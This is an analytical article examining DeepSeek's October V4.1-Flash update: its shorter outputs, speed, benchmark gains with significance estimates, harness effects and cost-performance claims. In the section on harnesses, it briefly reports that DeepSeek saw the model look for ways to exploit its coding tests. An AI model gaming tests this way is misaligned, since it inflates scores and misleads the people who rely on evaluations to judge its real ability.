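Another part of the process keeps the model from becoming too brief. To use its processors fully, DeepSeek has the model work on many tasks at once and starts training as soon as enough answers are ready. Short answers finish first, so if 1,000 answers are in progress and training starts after 200, the first batch will consist mostly of the shortest ones, whether or not they are typical. DeepSeek corrects for this by discarding some of the early short answers and limiting how many tasks from each dataset run at once.

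The weights may change while the model is still writing a long answer, so the beginning of the answer can come from an older version of the model than the end. DeepSeek limits the share of such answers and ignores tokens from versions that are too old.

DeepSeek penalized time as well as reasoning in Agent Team mode, where a lead agent gives parts of a task to teammates that work in parallel. The reward includes a bonus for working together and a penalty for the estimated duration of the longest chain of steps that must run one after another. If two teammates need 100 and 60 seconds for independent jobs, the penalty is based on 100 seconds when they work at the same time and 160 when one waits for the other. This encourages faster work but not necessarily fewer tokens, and every teammate's tokens cost money even when they save time.

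The last stage is on-policy distillation. The model being trained, called the student, writes an answer. At each position in that answer, a stronger model, the teacher, gives its own probability for every token in the vocabulary, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. A common measure of the difference between them is

D = Σ_v q(v) × ln(q(v) / p(v)),

where q(v) is the student's probability for token v and p(v) is the teacher's. Reinforcement learning with a simple reward gives one score for a whole answer, whereas distillation gives the student a detailed correction at every token. And because the student writes the text, it learns what the teacher would do after the student's own mistakes.

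DeepSeek used more than 40 teachers for the September version. The best teacher for each domain could come from a different stage of development or have a different architecture. The student learns from the teachers when to stop as well as what to write, since ending the reasoning is also a choice of token. If a teacher is concise in mathematics, the student will tend to be as well. The length of the released model's answers therefore depends on the teachers and on the mix of training data, which DeepSeek sometimes adjusted during the run. At this stage, the penalty affects length only indirectly, through what the teachers and the student learned earlier.

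### What DeepSeek has said about the October training

DeepSeek named only one technique in October, reinforcement learning with self-feedback. It credited the technique with better project building, but not with shorter outputs. In the Chinese version of the announcement, DeepSeek also discusses the two separately, with shorter outputs in a section on performance and cost, next to the work on particular harnesses, and self-feedback in a section on building projects from scratch.

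Neither version explains what self-feedback means, and the reports by DoNews and TechNode add nothing about the method. The term could describe a model that runs the program it has written, looks at the result and corrects the program before finishing. It could also mean that the model grades its finished attempts and that training uses these grades as rewards. Such grading would be useful for games and 3D scenes, because ordinary software tests can check whether a game starts, but not whether it looks good or is fun to play.

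Both readings are plausible for October because the September version already did something similar to each. It could inspect screenshots of its work and fix problems it saw, and DeepSeek had trained it to judge the quality of training tasks. These similarities don't show which reading is right.

This could also make the model's output either longer or shorter. A model that inspects and corrects its own work takes extra steps, which use extra tokens. But a model that has learned from its mistakes in training may get more things right the first time. DeepSeek says that the October model built its demonstration projects in very few rounds of interaction, which fits the second possibility. However, DeepSeek doesn't say how many rounds the September model would have needed.

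### Possible reasons for the shorter outputs

A stronger length penalty is the simplest explanation, but it can't be the only one if the higher benchmark scores are real. The table shows why, using the made-up problem from the derivation. It compares the original case with one where DeepSeek doubles k0 and one where the penalty stays the same but the model makes progress faster (a = 0.00016 and s = 5,000).

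| Hypothetical model | Effort 25 | Effort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12,900 tokens, 64% solved | 36,900 tokens, 79.2% solved |
| Double penalty | 7,300 tokens, 48% solved | 31,300 tokens, 78.4% solved |
| Faster progress | 10,400 tokens, 70% solved | 25,400 tokens, 79.5% solved |

Doubling the penalty removes about 5,500 tokens at both low and high effort, but it reduces accuracy a lot at low effort and hardly at all at high effort. A model that makes faster progress solves more problems and also stops sooner, because it reaches the point where further reasoning isn't worth the penalty earlier. DeepSeek could therefore have shortened outputs by making the model better at the tasks, without changing the penalty.

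A stronger penalty alone could raise accuracy if the September model often reasoned its way from a right answer to a wrong one. The eight reasoning benchmarks show little sign of this, since accuracy never fell as effort increased. It is more plausible on the agent tests, where scores sometimes dipped.

The effort numbers may also have changed meaning. The prompt instruction is the same as before, but the new weights may respond to it differently. If effort 100 in October produced about as much reasoning as effort 80 did in September, outputs would be much shorter and accuracy only slightly lower, even with no improvement in skill. Someone who compared the versions only at effort 100 could mistake this for greater efficiency. Comparing them at several effort values would show whether the October version is more accurate at the same output length across the range.

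New distillation is harder to separate from the other explanations because a student learns its teachers' habits. It may use fewer tokens because its teachers make faster progress or because they were trained with a stronger penalty. Merging is hard to separate for the same reason. The published weights don't show which of these steps DeepSeek used, so a better model, new teachers, or a stronger penalty on top of either would all fit what DeepSeek has reported.

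DeepSeek optimized the October version for several harnesses, including its own and Tencent's CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy, which may also have reduced token use. A model optimized for a harness's tools makes fewer faulty calls and uses fewer tokens recovering from them. If this accounts for much of the reduction, outputs should shrink more in those harnesses than in others, and hardly at all when the model answers without tools.

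## How much shorter are the outputs, and how much sooner are tasks finished?

DeepSeek gave no figure for either improvement. Neither the text of its October announcement nor the model card's description of the update includes a percentage or a time in seconds. The announcement's two images about performance are a table of benchmark scores and a graph of success rate against cost per task. The graph is only indirect evidence of length, because a cheaper task may have used less output, less input or more cached input. vLLM's guide repeats some of DeepSeek's benchmark scores from before and after the update, but on length it says only that DeepSeek reports shorter outputs.

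The October version wrote about 17% fewer tokens than the September version when tested by Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many AI models. This is the clearest measurement of output length. The evidence on task time is weaker.

### What "shorter" and "faster" can mean

An agent's final answer can get shorter without its total output getting shorter, and vice versa. The total output also includes the reasoning, the tool calls and the code. After fixing a bug, for example, an agent may finish with a 300-token summary, which may be all the user reads but is a small part of the total.

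"Faster" can also mean either a higher generation speed, in tokens per second, or less elapsed time from the user's request to the finished result. Generation speed depends heavily on the servers. Elapsed time also includes reading input and waiting for tools.

For example, generating 46,000 output tokens at 230 tokens per second takes 200 seconds. Cutting the output by 20%, to 36,800 tokens, reduces that to 160 seconds and saves the user 40 seconds, if all else is equal. Generating tokens 25% faster would save the same 40 seconds without shortening the output.

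The percentage saved is smaller if other parts of the task take time. If reading input takes 20 seconds and the tools take 180, the whole task drops from 400 seconds to 360, or by 10%.

A model can save much more time by taking fewer steps than by writing slightly less at each step, even if both save the same number of tokens. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* describes a test that replays real coding sessions with agents. Across the runs with DeepSeek's V4 models, the median input was 88,000 tokens and the median output was 413. At 230 tokens per second, 413 tokens take 1.8 seconds, so writing 20% less saves under 0.4 seconds. Skipping the step saves the full 1.8 seconds, plus the time for reading the input and running the tool.

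### The drop from September to October

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines ten tests, including office work, command-line tasks, physics problems and questions about long documents. The figures below are for both versions of the model at maximum effort, on version 4.3.2 of the index. The September figures come from Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) vs. Inkling (Xhigh)*, and the October figures from its *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*.

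| | September version | October version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens for the whole index | 253 million | 210 million | −17% |
| Tokens per second | 209 | 230 | +10% |

If Artificial Analysis rounded the October count to the nearest 10 million, the true drop is between 15% and 19%.

The two counts may not come from exactly the same tasks. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)* listed the same 253 million tokens for the September version on index version 4.3. Version 4.3.2 has newer editions of two of the ten tests, and the model's scores on both changed slightly while its token count did not, so Artificial Analysis probably regraded the old outputs instead of rerunning the model. If the new editions also changed some of the tasks, part of the 17% could come from the October version being tested on slightly different ones.

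The comparison also covers only maximum effort, so it doesn't show how much output shrank at the default effort of 50. At maximum effort, the October version scored higher on the index, whereas accuracy would normally fall if the new weights merely reasoned less.

The September version averaged 89,000 output tokens per task, including 63,000 for reasoning. A 17% cut would remove about 15,000 tokens, all of which could come from the reasoning, so users may not notice a difference in what they read.

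But the average per task may not have fallen by exactly 17%, because Artificial Analysis calculates it differently from the total. The average weights the ten tests as the index does, while tests with more tasks or longer outputs count for more in the total. The two measures can differ a lot. Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines, wrote 54% as many tokens as the September version in total but only 39% as many per task.

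### Shorter than before, but still long

Artificial Analysis calls the October version "very verbose". The model generated 210 million tokens, 50% more than the median of 140 million for comparable models. This is consistent with DeepSeek's claim, which compares the new version only with the previous one. The September version was 81% above the same median, so the update removed somewhat more than a third of the excess. To reach the median, the October version would have to cut its output by a third.

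The comparison group makes the model look wordier. Artificial Analysis compares it with other open-weights models of more than 150 billion parameters. Some of these answer without reasoning first, so they usually write less, which lowers the median. The October version also ran at maximum effort, which DeepSeek recommends only for the hardest tasks.

The counts vary considerably from one rival to another. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) vs. Mistral Medium 3.5* adds a model from the French company Mistral to the comparison. The times cover only generation, not the wait for the first token.

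| Model | Output tokens for the whole index | Output tokens per task | Tokens per second | Generation time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1-Flash, September version | 253 million | 89,000 | 209 | 312 seconds |
| Inkling | 137 million | 35,000 | 160 | 169 seconds |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 101 million | 26,000 | 165 | 149 seconds |

Both rivals wrote much less and took about half as long per task, but they also scored far lower, so their shorter outputs may not mean they are more efficient.

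Grok 4.5, from SpaceXAI, is a better comparison because it scored within a point of the September version on index version 4.3. It used 77 million tokens, less than a third as many as V4.1-Flash, so a similar score doesn't require such long outputs. But Grok took longer per task, 505 seconds compared with 414 for V4.1-Flash at the time, because it generated only 52 tokens per second.

The October version's output total can't be compared with that of July's V4-Flash-0731, because the two come from different versions of Artificial Analysis' index. *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max)* also lists 210 million output tokens, but the match is a coincidence. The July figure comes from index version 4.1, which had nine tests. It lacked three of the ten tests in version 4.3.2 and used an older edition of the command-line test Terminal-Bench. The median for comparable models was also only 62 million, though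 for a different group, models of similar price.

### Tokens per second

The October version runs at 230 tokens per second, ranking sixth of 79 comparable models for speed. It was 10% faster than the September version, but this could be due to the servers rather than the new weights.

Published speeds for the two versions can also reflect different server conditions, because the measurements may differ in age. Artificial Analysis now treats the September version as deprecated and measures its performance every 18 hours instead of every 6, according to its *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*.

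Because the weights are open, many companies offer the model, and they run it at very different speeds. On October 8, before the update, ModelIndex's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed speeds from 23 tokens per second at Relace to 218 at Makora. Generating 46,000 tokens would take 33 minutes at Relace and three and a half minutes at Makora. Switching to a faster provider could therefore save much more time than a 17% cut in output would.

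The wait before the first token also varied, from 0.36 seconds at DeepInfra to 3.7 seconds at GMICloud. The difference hardly matters for one question, but an agent waits at every step, so over 100 steps it adds up to more than five minutes.

Speeds also change quickly on the same hardware. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) describes a November test on a rack of Nvidia GB300 processors, in which a single agent received 848 tokens per second, up from 596 about a month earlier. The 42% increase must have come from better software, new model weights or different test conditions. A single agent's speed is also a poor guide to ordinary service, where many users share a rack.

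### Time per task

By a rough estimate, the October version needs about 25% less generation time than the September version. If a server generated all the tokens for the index one after another, the September version would need 336 hours (253 million tokens at 209 per second) and the October version 253 hours (210 million at 230). Shorter outputs account for 57 of the 83 hours saved, and higher speed for the other 26. Only the 57 hours, a 17% reduction, are clearly due to the model.

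This supports DeepSeek's claim that tasks finish sooner, but it doesn't measure total task time because it leaves out reading input and waiting for tools. If generation takes half of a task's elapsed time and nothing else changes, cutting generation time by 25% makes the task finish about 12% sooner.

Generation time can fall just as much without any change to the model. Artificial Analysis gave the September version 414 seconds of generation time per task on version 4.3 of its index and 312 seconds on version 4.3.2. That is also a drop of 25%, although the token counts were identical. The listed speed rose only from 194 to 209 tokens per second, which would account for about 30 of the 102 seconds. The rest presumably comes from other speed data or a change in the calculation. Someone who compared the 414 seconds with a later figure for the October version could therefore credit the new weights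 with an improvement that had already happened.

Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek*, an overview of the company's models, lists a time per task of 13.9 minutes (834 seconds) for the October version, which almost certainly measures something different from the September version's 312 seconds. It is 2.7 times as long, and at 230 tokens per second, the model could write about 192,000 tokens in that time, more than twice the September version's average. On another page, Artificial Analysis defines time per task as output tokens divided by a speed that includes the wait for the first token. If the 13.9 minutes use this definition, they include waiting time that the 312 seconds leave out.

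The overview is more useful for comparing models. V4-Pro took 15.3 minutes at high effort, about 10% longer than the October version at maximum. Turning reasoning off doesn't always save time. V4-Pro took longer without reasoning, 15.9 minutes, so it must have written more tokens outside the reasoning or generated them more slowly.

Artificial Analysis also publishes an "end-to-end response time", which estimates how long a model takes to reason and then write a 500-token answer. For the September version this was 12.9 seconds, including about 9.6 seconds of reasoning, or about 2,000 tokens at 209 tokens per second. The figures for Inkling and Mistral Medium 3.5 also work out to 2,000 reasoning tokens, although the three models reason at very different lengths on the index. Artificial Analysis apparently assumes the same amount of reasoning for each of them. If it does so for the October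 version too, this measure would improve with a faster server but not with shorter reasoning.

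## How much did DeepSeek's own benchmark scores rise?

DeepSeek has published scores for both versions on ten benchmarks, and the October version did better on all ten. The gains range from 2.0 to 11.1 points and average 5.0.

The table's October scores come from DeepSeek's change log, and the others come from its September technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. The rivals are Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. All scores are out of 100. According to vLLM, DeepSeek measured its published V4.1-Flash scores at maximum reasoning effort.

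| Benchmark | September version | October version | Change | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 36.8 | 42.6 | +5.8 | 56.3 | 44.5 | 43.5 | – |
| Same, text-only questions | 39.1 | 44.0 | +4.9 | – | – | – | 42.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 31.2 | 42.3 | +11.1 | 51.8 | 39.9 | 12.6 | 37.9 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.2 | 77.0 | +2.8 | 74.0 | 73.0 | 67.5 | 66.9 |
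| ProgramBench | 20.3 | 29.1 | +8.8 | 37.0 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 19.0 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 65.4 | 68.2 | +2.8 | 75.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| AutomationBench | 54.8 | 60.5 | +5.7 | 50.3 | 45.8 | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 31.8 | 35.4 | +3.6 | 28.6 | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.5 |
| Apex Bench v1.1 | – | 72.1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Chartography | 78.9 | 83.0 | +4.1 | 84.0 | 79.9 | 68.1 | – |
| BabyVision | 89.6 | 92.5 | +2.9 | 94.1 | 88.9 | 85.7 | – |
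| ZeroBench | 49.0 | 51.0 | +2.0 | 52.0 | 53.0 | 41.0 | – |

A one-point gain is a bigger improvement on some tests than on others. On ProgramBench, the 8.8-point gain means 43% more attempts succeeded. On BabyVision, the September version was only 10.4 points short of a perfect score, so the 2.9-point gain removed more than a quarter of its errors.

Most of these gains are much smaller than those of the September release. V4.1-Flash scored 19.8 points higher than V4-Flash on DeepSWE and 24.2 points higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0. However, the score on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam rose more in October, by 4.9 points, than in September, when it rose by 1.3 points despite the new architecture.

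### What the benchmarks measure

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from more than 100 subjects, according to *Inside AI's Need for Speed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The score is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. The scores listed here are for the model working without tools, using only its own knowledge and reasoning. The September version scored 36.8 this way and 63.9 with tools.

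The score on the full set rose by 5.8 points and the score on the text-only part by 4.9, so the score on questions with images must have risen by more than 5.8. If one question in seven has an image, for example, that gain would be about 11 points.

In Terminal-Bench, an agent completes tasks on a computer by typing commands, and automatic tests check whether it succeeded. DeepSeek describes the tasks in version 4.0 as science-oriented and says they require expert knowledge. They are much harder than those in version 2.1. Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on version 2.1 but 12.6 on version 4.0, and the September version of V4.1-Flash scored 90.6 and 31.2. In September, DeepSeek named this benchmark as an example of where V4.1-Flash still trailed much larger models. The October version improved the most on this benchmark.

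Three benchmarks test software development:

- **DeepSWE** consists of software engineering tasks, and the score is the share that the agent resolves.
- **NL2Repo-Bench** tests whether an agent can turn a written description into a complete code repository.
- **ProgramBench** tests whether an agent can produce a whole program. An attempt counts as a success if the program scores at least 0.95 on a hidden set of tests.

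The ProgramBench rule is strict, and some tasks may be impossible to pass. For a separate experiment, DeepSeek kept only the 172 tasks on which the benchmark's own reference solution passes at least 95% of the hidden tests.

AutomationBench tests agents on work in online business software, according to Artificial Analysis. DeepSeek uses the public part of the benchmark. Agents' Last Exam is a broader collection of agent tasks, some of which include images. The score on both is the share of tasks solved in a single attempt.

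The October version scored 72.1 on Apex Bench, another agent benchmark with some visual material, unrelated to the mathematics test MathArena Apex. DeepSeek didn't publish a September score for Apex Bench. An experimental version of V4-Flash with image input scored 36.5 in August, but the August entry doesn't list the edition of the test, so the two scores may not be comparable.

The last three benchmarks are visual. Chartography tests reading of professional charts, and BabyVision tests visual reasoning that depends little on language. ZeroBench consists of very hard questions about images. Its scoring is more lenient, because a question counts as solved if any of five attempts is correct. If all questions were equally hard, a score of 49 would mean a single attempt succeeds 12.6% of the time, and a score of 51 would mean 13.3%.

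### Comparison with rival models

The update moved V4.1-Flash past GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ProgramBench and Chartography. The October version leads GPT-5.6 Sol on eight of the ten benchmarks with scores for both models, up from five for the September version. It still trails on Humanity's Last Exam and ZeroBench.

V4.1-Flash still leads Opus 5 on the same three benchmarks as in September: DeepSWE, AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam. It still trails on the other seven, but the gaps have narrowed. Opus 5's lead fell from 20.6 points to 9.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and from 16.7 to 7.9 on ProgramBench, and it is now less than two points on the three visual tests. The largest remaining gap is 13.7 points, on Humanity's Last Exam.

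The October version scores higher than the open-weights models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on nearly every benchmark. Kimi K3 still leads by 0.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a difference too small to mean much.

The comparison includes Opus 5 but leaves out stronger models. The technical report names Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as top-tier but gives no scores for them, and it includes no Google model. DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash feels much like Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra in daily use but still trails them on the hardest tasks. It also warns that similar benchmark scores don't mean the model matches the leading closed systems on complex problems.

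### Could the gains be due to chance?

Because a language model's choice of tokens is partly random, it may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. If it makes n independent attempts and succeeds with probability p, the standard error of its score, the typical size of the random deviation, is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n).

For Humanity's Last Exam, with one attempt at each of 2,500 questions, the standard error is 0.96 points for the September version's score and 0.99 for the October version's. The standard error of the difference is √(0.96² + 0.99²) = 1.4 points. The gain of 5.8 points is more than four times as large, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 3.1 to 8.5 points.

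The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because both versions answered the same questions. What matters then is how many answers changed. If a share b of the questions went from wrong to right and a share c from right to wrong, the standard error of the gain is

SE = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n).

With b = 15.8% and c = 10%, for example, it is 1.0 points instead of 1.4. Readers can't calculate b and c from published averages, so DeepSeek would have to release the results for each question.

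For the agent benchmarks, it is more useful to turn the calculation around and ask how many attempts each version would need for the gain to exceed 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance:

n = 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ is the September score and p₂ is the October score. The number of attempts is the number of tasks times the number of runs per task, so 50 tasks with three runs each make 150 attempts.

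| Benchmark | Gain in points | Attempts needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 11.1 | 140 |
| ProgramBench | 8.8 | 180 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.8 | 540 |
| AutomationBench | 5.7 | 580 |
| Chartography | 4.1 | 700 |
| BabyVision | 2.9 | 740 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 3.6 | 1,320 |
| DeepSWE | 2.8 | 1,810 |

The gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0 would be clear even in a small test. ProgramBench has at least 172 tasks, so two runs of each would be enough for its gain to reach the threshold. The gain on DeepSWE is more doubtful. DeepSeek ran the September version eight times on each DeepSWE task in its harness comparison. At that rate, the benchmark would need about 226 tasks for a gain of 2.8 points to reach the threshold. The change log doesn't give the number of runs behind the October scores.

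These numbers are on the cautious side. If a model almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves others, its average varies less between runs than the formula assumes, so fewer attempts are enough. But the formula accounts only for chance variation between attempts. Showing that a gain would carry over to new tasks of the same kind requires a benchmark with many different tasks, and repeating the same ones doesn't help.

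The rise on ZeroBench, from 49 to 51, could easily be due to chance. Every ZeroBench score DeepSeek lists is a whole number, which suggests a set of 100 questions. If so, the new model solved only two more than the old one, and it would take thousands of questions to reliably detect a two-point gain.

All ten scores rose, but DeepSeek listed 19 benchmarks in September, and the change log has October scores for only these ten. The rises would be strong evidence of improvement if DeepSeek had chosen the ten benchmarks in advance. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, ten chosen in advance would all rise only once in 1,024 times. But at least ten of 19 would rise half the time, and a company could then publish only those.

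The nine missing benchmarks are GPQA Diamond, Codeforces, MathArena Apex, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 3.0, Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and three cybersecurity tests. Little room for improvement could explain the absence of some, such as GPQA Diamond, where the September version scored 90.9, but not MathArena Apex (65.6) or Terminal-Bench 3.0 (30.0). The omissions matter most for the claim that the model reasons better, because Humanity's Last Exam without tools is the only reasoning test still reported. An update that improves agent work could leave performance in competition mathematics unchanged or slightly worse, and these scores wouldn't show it.

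### How much the harness matters

DeepSeek didn't test both versions in the same way. It ran Terminal-Bench 4.0 in the minimal mode of its own DeepSeek Harness in September and in Anthropic's Claude Code in October. For DeepSWE, it names the harness as mini-SWE in September and Mini-SWE-V2 in October, which may be a newer edition or only a more precise name.

The technical report shows how much such a change can matter. DeepSeek ran the September version at maximum effort in eight configurations, changing only the harness and keeping the weights, sampling settings and tasks the same.

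| Harness | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | 74.2 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | 72.6 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 70.5 | 85.8 |
| Claude Code | 69.8 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | 67.6 | 85.8 |
| Pi | 66.2 | 86.1 |
| Codex | 65.6 | 84.1 |
| OpenCode | 65.5 | 85.0 |

The scores vary by 8.7 points on DeepSWE and 6.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. With eight runs per task, chance is unlikely to produce the DeepSWE spread unless the benchmark has only a few dozen tasks.

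DeepSeek concludes that the model's abilities transfer well between harnesses. That is reasonable for someone choosing a model, since the September version did well in all eight configurations. Even its lowest DeepSWE score, 65.5, is higher than the 62.7 DeepSeek reports for V4-Pro. But the spread across configurations is three times as large as the 2.8-point gain, which is a serious problem for measuring that gain.

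DeepSeek's two main reported scores, 74.2 and 90.6, are also the highest in their columns. DeepSeek says it used mini-SWE for DeepSWE to match the benchmark's official setup, which is a good reason. But the averages across the eight configurations are 69.0 and 87.0, and someone using another harness should expect scores closer to those. The choice of configuration also affects the ranking. In September, V4.1-Flash beat Opus 5's 74.0 on DeepSWE by 0.2 points, but it would have fallen short in the other seven configurations. The October version's lead is larger, at 3.0 points, but still smaller than the spread across configurations.

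The switch to Claude Code could have made the gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0 look smaller or larger than it was. On version 2.1, the September model scored 2.6 points lower in Claude Code than in DeepSeek's minimal mode. If the same holds for version 4.0, the model improved by more than 11.1 points. But version 4.0 has different and harder tasks, and the September model might have done better on them in Claude Code. The 11.1-point gain is larger than the spread in scores on either of the two benchmarks in the table, so the harness probably doesn't account for all of it.

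AutomationBench shows that other changes in a test can matter even more. DeepSeek gave V4-Flash 25.1 on the benchmark's public tasks in July and 37.7 in the September report, although the model's other scores stayed the same. V4-Pro likewise went from 31.8 to 43.2. Most likely, a new edition of the benchmark or a new way of running it added more than 11 points to each model's score. DeepSeek names edition 1.0.6 for both versions of V4.1-Flash, so the rise from 54.8 to 60.5 shouldn't be affected. Comparing the October score with V4-Flash's July score instead of its September one would increase the apparent progress from 22.8 points to 35.4, probably only because the test changed.

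An agent's score also depends on which files and websites it can access. A project's version history, or a package stored on the machine or available online, may contain the finished solution. In September, DeepSeek restricted internet access in its coding tests and removed version history, temporary build files and stored packages. It still saw the model look for ways to exploit the tests, so a higher score can come partly from exploiting them better. The change log doesn't describe the precautions for the October tests.

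Humanity's Last Exam provides the best evidence of a real improvement. The gain is well above the sampling error, and the model answers without tools, so the harness can have little effect on the score. The gains on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and ProgramBench are probably real too, but their size is less certain. The published scores on DeepSWE and ZeroBench are consistent with no improvement.

### The "wish-driven programming" demonstrations

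None of these scores measures "wish-driven programming", the ability named in the title of DeepSeek's October announcement. DeepSeek illustrates it with four short animations. Three show the Forbidden City model, the racing game and the Portal 2 recreation, which DeepSeek's model built in the free game engine Godot. The fourth shows Valley of Ages, a 3D scene that follows a landscape from prehistoric times to the present.

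These projects are difficult because a game needs graphics, controls and rules that work together, and an error in any of them can make it unplayable. The animations show that the model can produce something that looks right for a few seconds, but not whether the racing game keeps score correctly, how much of Portal 2 works or how many attempts DeepSeek discarded.

Four examples would be weak evidence of reliability even if DeepSeek hadn't selected them. A model that fails on more than half of all projects, succeeding only 47% of the time, still has about a 5% chance of four successes in a row. Because DeepSeek did select them, the true success rate could be much lower. The announcement also has no results from the September version on the same projects, which it may have been able to build too.

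ProgramBench and NL2Repo-Bench are the closest measurements available, and the October version improved on both. It scored 29.1 on ProgramBench, so about seven in ten attempts fell short of the required 95%. A program that misses this strict standard may still be useful, but the score gives a more sober picture than the animations. The benchmarks also test something slightly different, because hidden tests only work when a program's correct behavior is known in advance, while a user who asks for "a racing game" leaves most decisions to the model and judges the result partly by taste.

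A proper test of wish-driven programming would use perhaps 100 short requests, written by people outside DeepSeek and kept secret until the test. Both versions would attempt each request several times in the same harness, at the same effort level, with no human help after the first message. The testers would publish every result.

Scoring would need both scripts and people. Scripts could check whether the program starts, responds to controls, runs for ten minutes without crashing and includes everything the request mentions. People could judge appearance and enjoyment by trying one result from each version, without knowing which is which, and choosing the better one. With 100 requests, each compared once, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the October version would have to win about 60 comparisons to show a clear advantage. The model shouldn't grade its own work, because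 DeepSeek trained it with self-feedback and its grades may be biased toward the kind of result it learned to produce.

The testers would also have to fix the time limit and the number of agents. On the 172 selected ProgramBench tasks, DeepSeek found that a single agent using the September version succeeded in 12.8% of attempts with one hour and in 20.4% at its best. A team of agents reached 30.0% with eight hours. On FrontierSWE v2, a harder set of software projects, extending the limit from 1 hour to 20 raised a single agent's score from 10.5 to 28.2 and a team's from 13.5 to 32.9. DeepSeek calls these results preliminary and compared the best configurations it had found for each. Even so, extra time or agents raised scores by as much as the October update did, so readers can't learn much about the new weights from a demonstration unless they know its time limit and team size.

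## What does DeepSeek's cost-performance curve show?

*DeepSeek新模型登场，用户要给AI付的钱又少了* (Dale, 2026) reports that the October version's best result on DeepSeek's chart is a 77.0% success rate at about 1.3 yuan per task. That is roughly $0.19 at seven yuan to the dollar. The September version's best result is about 74%. The chart covers only DeepSWE v1.1, a software engineering benchmark, and the gain in score on it could be due to chance. DeepSeek's claim about cost and performance therefore depends heavily on how much the cost fell.

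### Pareto improvement and Pareto frontier

DeepSeek claims both a Pareto improvement on the September version and a Pareto optimum among all available models. Both claims depend on whether one model dominates another. If s is a model's success rate and c its cost per task, model A dominates model B when

s_A ≥ s_B and c_A ≤ c_B,

and A is strictly better on at least one of the two.

Suppose the old version of a model solves 70% of tasks at $0.20 each. A new version that solves 72% at $0.15 each is a Pareto improvement, because it solves more tasks for less money. If the new version cost $0.25 per task, it would not be one, because users would pay more for the higher success rate.

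The Pareto frontier consists of the models that no other model dominates. If another model solves 75% at $0.10, a new version that solves 72% at $0.15 is still a Pareto improvement over the old one, but it isn't on the frontier. A new version that solves 80% at $0.30 is on the frontier if no other model reaches 80%, but it isn't a Pareto improvement because it costs more than the old version, which was $0.20.

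A model can be on the frontier without being a good choice for most people, because the frontier always includes the highest-scoring model, however expensive it is, and the cheapest model, even if it rarely succeeds.

Because V4.1-Flash has an effort setting, each version has a cost-performance curve with several points. The October version is a Pareto improvement across the whole curve only if each September point is dominated by an October point. Suppose the September version solves 66% at $0.08 on low effort and 74% at $0.20 on high effort, while the October version solves 70% at $0.09 on low effort and 77% at $0.19 on high effort. The October version is better at high effort, but a user who can spend only $0.08 is better off with the September version.

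### What is on the chart

The chart plots Pass@1 against average cost per task. DeepSeek ran 1017 in the mini-swe-v2 harness. Dale writes that the chart shows several reasoning settings for each model and that some foreign models with similar scores cost far more. The Japanese news site Gigazine reports that 1017 scores higher on the chart than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

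The cost axis is logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal ratios. On an axis from $0.10 to $10, a 15-fold difference in cost takes up 59% of the width, but a 17% saving takes up only 4%. Such a chart works well for comparing DeepSeek with expensive rivals, but a modest saving between two versions of the same model is hard to see.

Dale compares the chart to a "kill line", below which rivals can't survive. In August, Rai (2026) had already mentioned a DeepSeek "death zone" for "costlier or less capable models" in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*. Strictly, a model is dominated only if another is at least as capable and costs no more, so a more expensive model that solves more tasks can still be worth buying.

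Some models score higher. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* lists developer-reported scores of 79.0 for Meta's Muse Wonder Full, 78.8 for the regular Muse Wonder and 77.9 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. One of them would displace 1017 from the frontier only if it also cost no more per task, and the list doesn't include costs. The list also mixes results from different harnesses. For example, Moonshot used Claude Code for Kimi K3.1 Pro's 75.5, while Google used mini-swe-agent.

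The gaps are also small for a benchmark of this size. According to the research organization Epoch AI, DeepSWE has 113 tasks, and its public leaderboard runs each model four times on each task. Even with eight runs per task, the same cautious formula as before gives a standard error of about 2.0 points for the difference between the September and October scores. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.8-point gain is then −1.2 to +6.8 points. The October version's 2.9-point lead over GPT-6 Astra's leaderboard score is just as uncertain.

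Princeton's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* plots cost against accuracy for another coding benchmark and adds bars for the lowest and highest result across runs. Such bars show when two models are too close to rank.

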